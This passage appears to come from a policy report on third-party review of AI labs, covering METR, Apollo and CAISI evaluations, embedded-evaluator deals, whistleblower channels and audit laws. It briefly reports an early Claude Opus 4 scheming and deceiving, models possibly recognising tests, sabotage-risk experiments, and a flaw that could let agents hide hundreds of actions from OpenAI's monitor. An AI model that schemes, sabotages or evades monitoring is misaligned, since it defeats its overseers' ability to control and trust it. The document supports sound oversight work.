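Some of these tests led OpenAI to change a product. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent. An intruder who combined them with another attack could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the product's biological safeguards, and some led to engineering changes.

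Apollo went further when it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even inside the company. According to the model's system card, Anthropic had noticed similar problems itself, and later training largely fixed them. Anthropic might have done the same training without Apollo's advice.

The two institutes did this work under voluntary agreements and could not block a release. They could tell OpenAI that a safeguard was weak, but they could not check whether the company had followed the rest of its safety plan.

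### METR's reviews

METR's reviews go deeper because Anthropic has shown it unpublished material. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, and both documents went through several revisions before publication. METR thought the redactions were justified on balance.

The best-documented review is METR's assessment of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. On February 11, 2026, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, including five passages it withheld from the public. It also shared a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting arguments were weak. Its main objection was that Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's artificial scenarios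 as tests, in which case good behaviour in them proved little.

The private answers revealed faults that a reader of the public report could not have found. An automated scan for training exercises that reward a model for seeking power had failed on 4% of the exercises, although staff had done a basic check of those by hand. An experiment on covert sabotage also had methodological problems, which Anthropic said had probably made the model look better at sabotage than it was. That was mildly reassuring about the model, but the problems made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in the other experiments.

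METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on February 25, and Anthropic returned a revised report six days later. METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had not specified, in testable terms, what abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage. METR also advised Anthropic to monitor nearly all internal use of its coding agent instead of about 10%. Readers can look for the monitored share in later risk reports.

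By then Opus 4.6 had been on the market for weeks, so the review could not have affected the decision to release it. METR counted the absence of major incidents since the launch as evidence that the risk was low.

The next review, by METR, covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR found that the evidence did not support the section's conclusion, but what it learned about one survey is more revealing. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could do the job of an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three thought this was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

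In March, METR had accepted that all five changed their answers, though it worried that the follow-up had pressured them. For the later review, it received the survey questions and more detail about the follow-up. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The survey's lowest option was also "<50%", so an employee who thought there was a 40% chance would have counted as evidence of low risk. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer.

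METR missed an error in the survey in March, then found it a few weeks later with better records. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests. Reporting only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been accurate, but it would have given readers too much confidence in Anthropic's reasoning.

METR also reviewed four companies at once in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. Each company received a private report.

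The non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the system. OpenAI told the researchers it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

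| Review | What the reviewers could see | Dates in 2026 | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to questions | February 11 to March 4 | Could redact passages or veto the whole review |
| Automated research section, Anthropic | Survey questions, results of internal monitoring, internal review | March 6 to April 27 | Could redact passages or veto the whole review |
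| *Frontier Risk Report*, four companies | Internal models with their reasoning, other unpublished evidence | Covers February to March | Chose which unpublished evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control |
| Monitoring system, OpenAI | Code, documentation, some technical staff | July 21 to August 11 | Allowed only a broad summary, and could redact it without METR or Redwood disclosing that |

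METR does not accept payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models and it depends on them for future access. Anthropic did not use its veto, and the only redaction in the two reviews was a minor point that METR rephrased to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 was trained.

In these cases, reviewers who attacked a safeguard led the company to repair it, which is closer to a change in practice than the text revisions prompted by reviewers who read an argument. OpenAI probably would not have fixed the flaws without the reviewers, because it didn't know about them, though it might have found some itself while expanding the monitors that summer.

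### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic volunteered for most of this scrutiny. Its policy requires a full outside review only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one or when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model. A report counts as heavily redacted if the chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the trust thinks readers of the public version couldn't judge its conclusion.

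Anthropic selects the reviewer, subject to the trust's approval. It bars organisations and people with a financial interest in the company, and people with close personal relationships there. It also tries to avoid teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI developers continuing to hire them. Reviewers must not disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. As written, these terms are better than those METR accepted in the spring.

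The timing of the reviews is less satisfactory. Reviewers receive a risk report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The chief executive approves the report before it goes to the board, so the main decision comes before the reviewers' criticism. Anthropic wants to move towards having reviewers finish before the board sees the report, and says it may require this later.

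About once a year, Anthropic must also hire a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, which is the closest the policy comes to an audit. The reviewer looks at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could confirm that the August risk report appeared within six months without assessing whether its "low" rating was right. The policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing the findings.

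### The embedded-evaluator pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Sam Altman called it a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since carried out the pledge very differently.

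Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, was a weak example of independence, because Anthropic pays it directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing this kind of commercial tie. A firm that hopes to sell more services with Anthropic has an obvious reason not to embarrass it.

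METR's arrangement is much stronger. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval.

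UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and details of a model's architecture. METR can tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the redactions. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the METR researchers as they would to colleagues. METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Others have less access, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish.

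OpenAI announced four assessors on November 16, each with a defined subject: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying they will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Size or length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
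| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | Can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First of two planned assessments | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Continuing collaboration | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

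Transluce, a non-profit research lab, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. But Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report to the OpenAI board committee that oversees safety. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes a right to explain the limits of its work in public, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. These rights are important because a reader who knows what the assessors couldn't see can judge how much the findings prove.

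The limits on assessors' access to employees and their messages are harder to defend. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. That rule would probably deter an employee who wanted to report a hidden breach. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

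Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a company shouldn't have the final say over an investigation of itself. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' announcements support much of the article's description.

None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. This is the most serious omission for anyone asking whether safety plans work. The assessments examine how models behave and how well OpenAI tests and monitors them. METR's remit at Anthropic does cover safety practices, so METR is better placed to compare a developer's plan with its daily work. A report that used logs to check whether a developer followed even one clause of its policy would be more informative than most of the public evidence so far.

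### Staff who report breaches

Employees already have the access that outside evaluators are negotiating for. A safety plan can give employees a way to report what they know.

Anthropic's staff can choose who receives their anonymous reports, and the options include an executive who does not report to the officer in charge of the policy. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly and protect the person who complained from retaliation. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board, but it only "may" tell the public.

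California's SB 53 makes part of this compulsory. Large developers must have an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports with directors at least quarterly. They may not retaliate against employees who report a breach of the law or a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that a filter was off might not qualify.

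According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. All three have called the new assessment programme a retreat from Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz doesn't claim to know whether the dismissals were justified, but he thinks they could discourage other staff from speaking to assessors. An approved list of contacts would discourage them further, because the company would know who had talked.

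### Proposals and laws for audits

All the reviews described so far depended on a company's invitation. Some researchers and legislators want regular audits against a standard, so that results can be compared across years and companies.

Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, propose the narrowest kind of outside review, in which a third party checks whether a developer has kept to its own plan. They give minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive options for six practical choices, including who does the review, which sources the reviewer can use, how the reviewer judges compliance and what the public learns. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but warn that the reviews could leak sensitive information, cost money and damage a company's reputation.

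As with the American statutes, a company with an empty plan would pass easily. The review is still useful because it answers a question that nobody outside the companies can currently answer, and doesn't require anyone to agree on how dangerous a model is.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes more ambitious audits, in which auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's claims and judge its practices against outside standards. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much confidence an audit can justify. The first is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At the fourth, auditors verify continuously and use methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

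This scale would help readers compare the arrangements above. METR's three-week review of a sabotage report and its team's continuing presence at Anthropic could both be described as "METR reviewed Anthropic's safety", but they would justify very different degrees of confidence.

Legislators are slowly starting to require audits. SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, so the first results will arrive more than four years after the first safety plan. In Europe, the code of practice calls for signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator.

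Two California bills deal with auditors. As first drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Each body would have written its own standards, subject to the Attorney General's approval, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek an audit, but also a reason to choose the most lenient body. AB 1405 would make auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report an auditor's misconduct, but it would not require developers to hire an auditor.

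In the voluntary White House accord of September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to use independent outside auditors or evaluators. Each company has picked its own assessors and negotiated its own terms, and there is no common standard for judging whether it has done enough. OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, but thezvi thinks they fall well short of Altman's earlier pledge. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that independent auditing would remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies make their commitments firm and public. Amodei now wants Congress to require audits and embedded evaluators, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after his first essay.

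### Objections to auditing

An auditor can establish whether the monitors were on before June 1 without settling how dangerous Heron is. This answers critics who say auditors have nothing to audit against because experts don't agree on how to measure a model's dangerous abilities. Evaluators have also begun to standardise their own working conditions. Transluce will describe its access at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum.

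The conflict of interest is probably a bigger problem, and another industry provides good evidence on it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

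The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure than an AI company's safety. But audits of AI developers could use all three measures. A government or an industry fund could collect the fees and assign the auditor, and a second team could repeat a sample of the tests. METR's refusal of payment solves only part of the problem, because a company that dislikes its findings can still withdraw access.

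Also, very few people can do this work. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He notes that large banks, Anthropic's comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. The Hugging Face investigation supports his point. According to Mother Jones, three researchers had a total of six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Random sampling helps a small team cover more material, provided that the team chooses the sample, but it doesn't help much with questions nobody has thought to ask.

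Developers worry that evaluators will take secrets to their rivals. To guard against this in the OpenAI monitoring review, the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them. Confidentiality can justify removing a technical detail from a published review, but not hiding the fact that something was removed. METR can disclose its redactions at Anthropic, but it could not do so in the OpenAI review.

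The last common objection is that audits favour large companies, which is the basis of David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. He thinks the fixed costs would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses use. If an annual audit cost $5 million, it would take 0.025% of the revenue of a developer earning $20 billion, but 1% of the revenue of one earning $500 million. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, as California and New York already do for safety plans with their $500 million threshold. The cost would then be hardest on developers just above the threshold, which might have to pay as much as OpenAI for an auditor from the same small pool.
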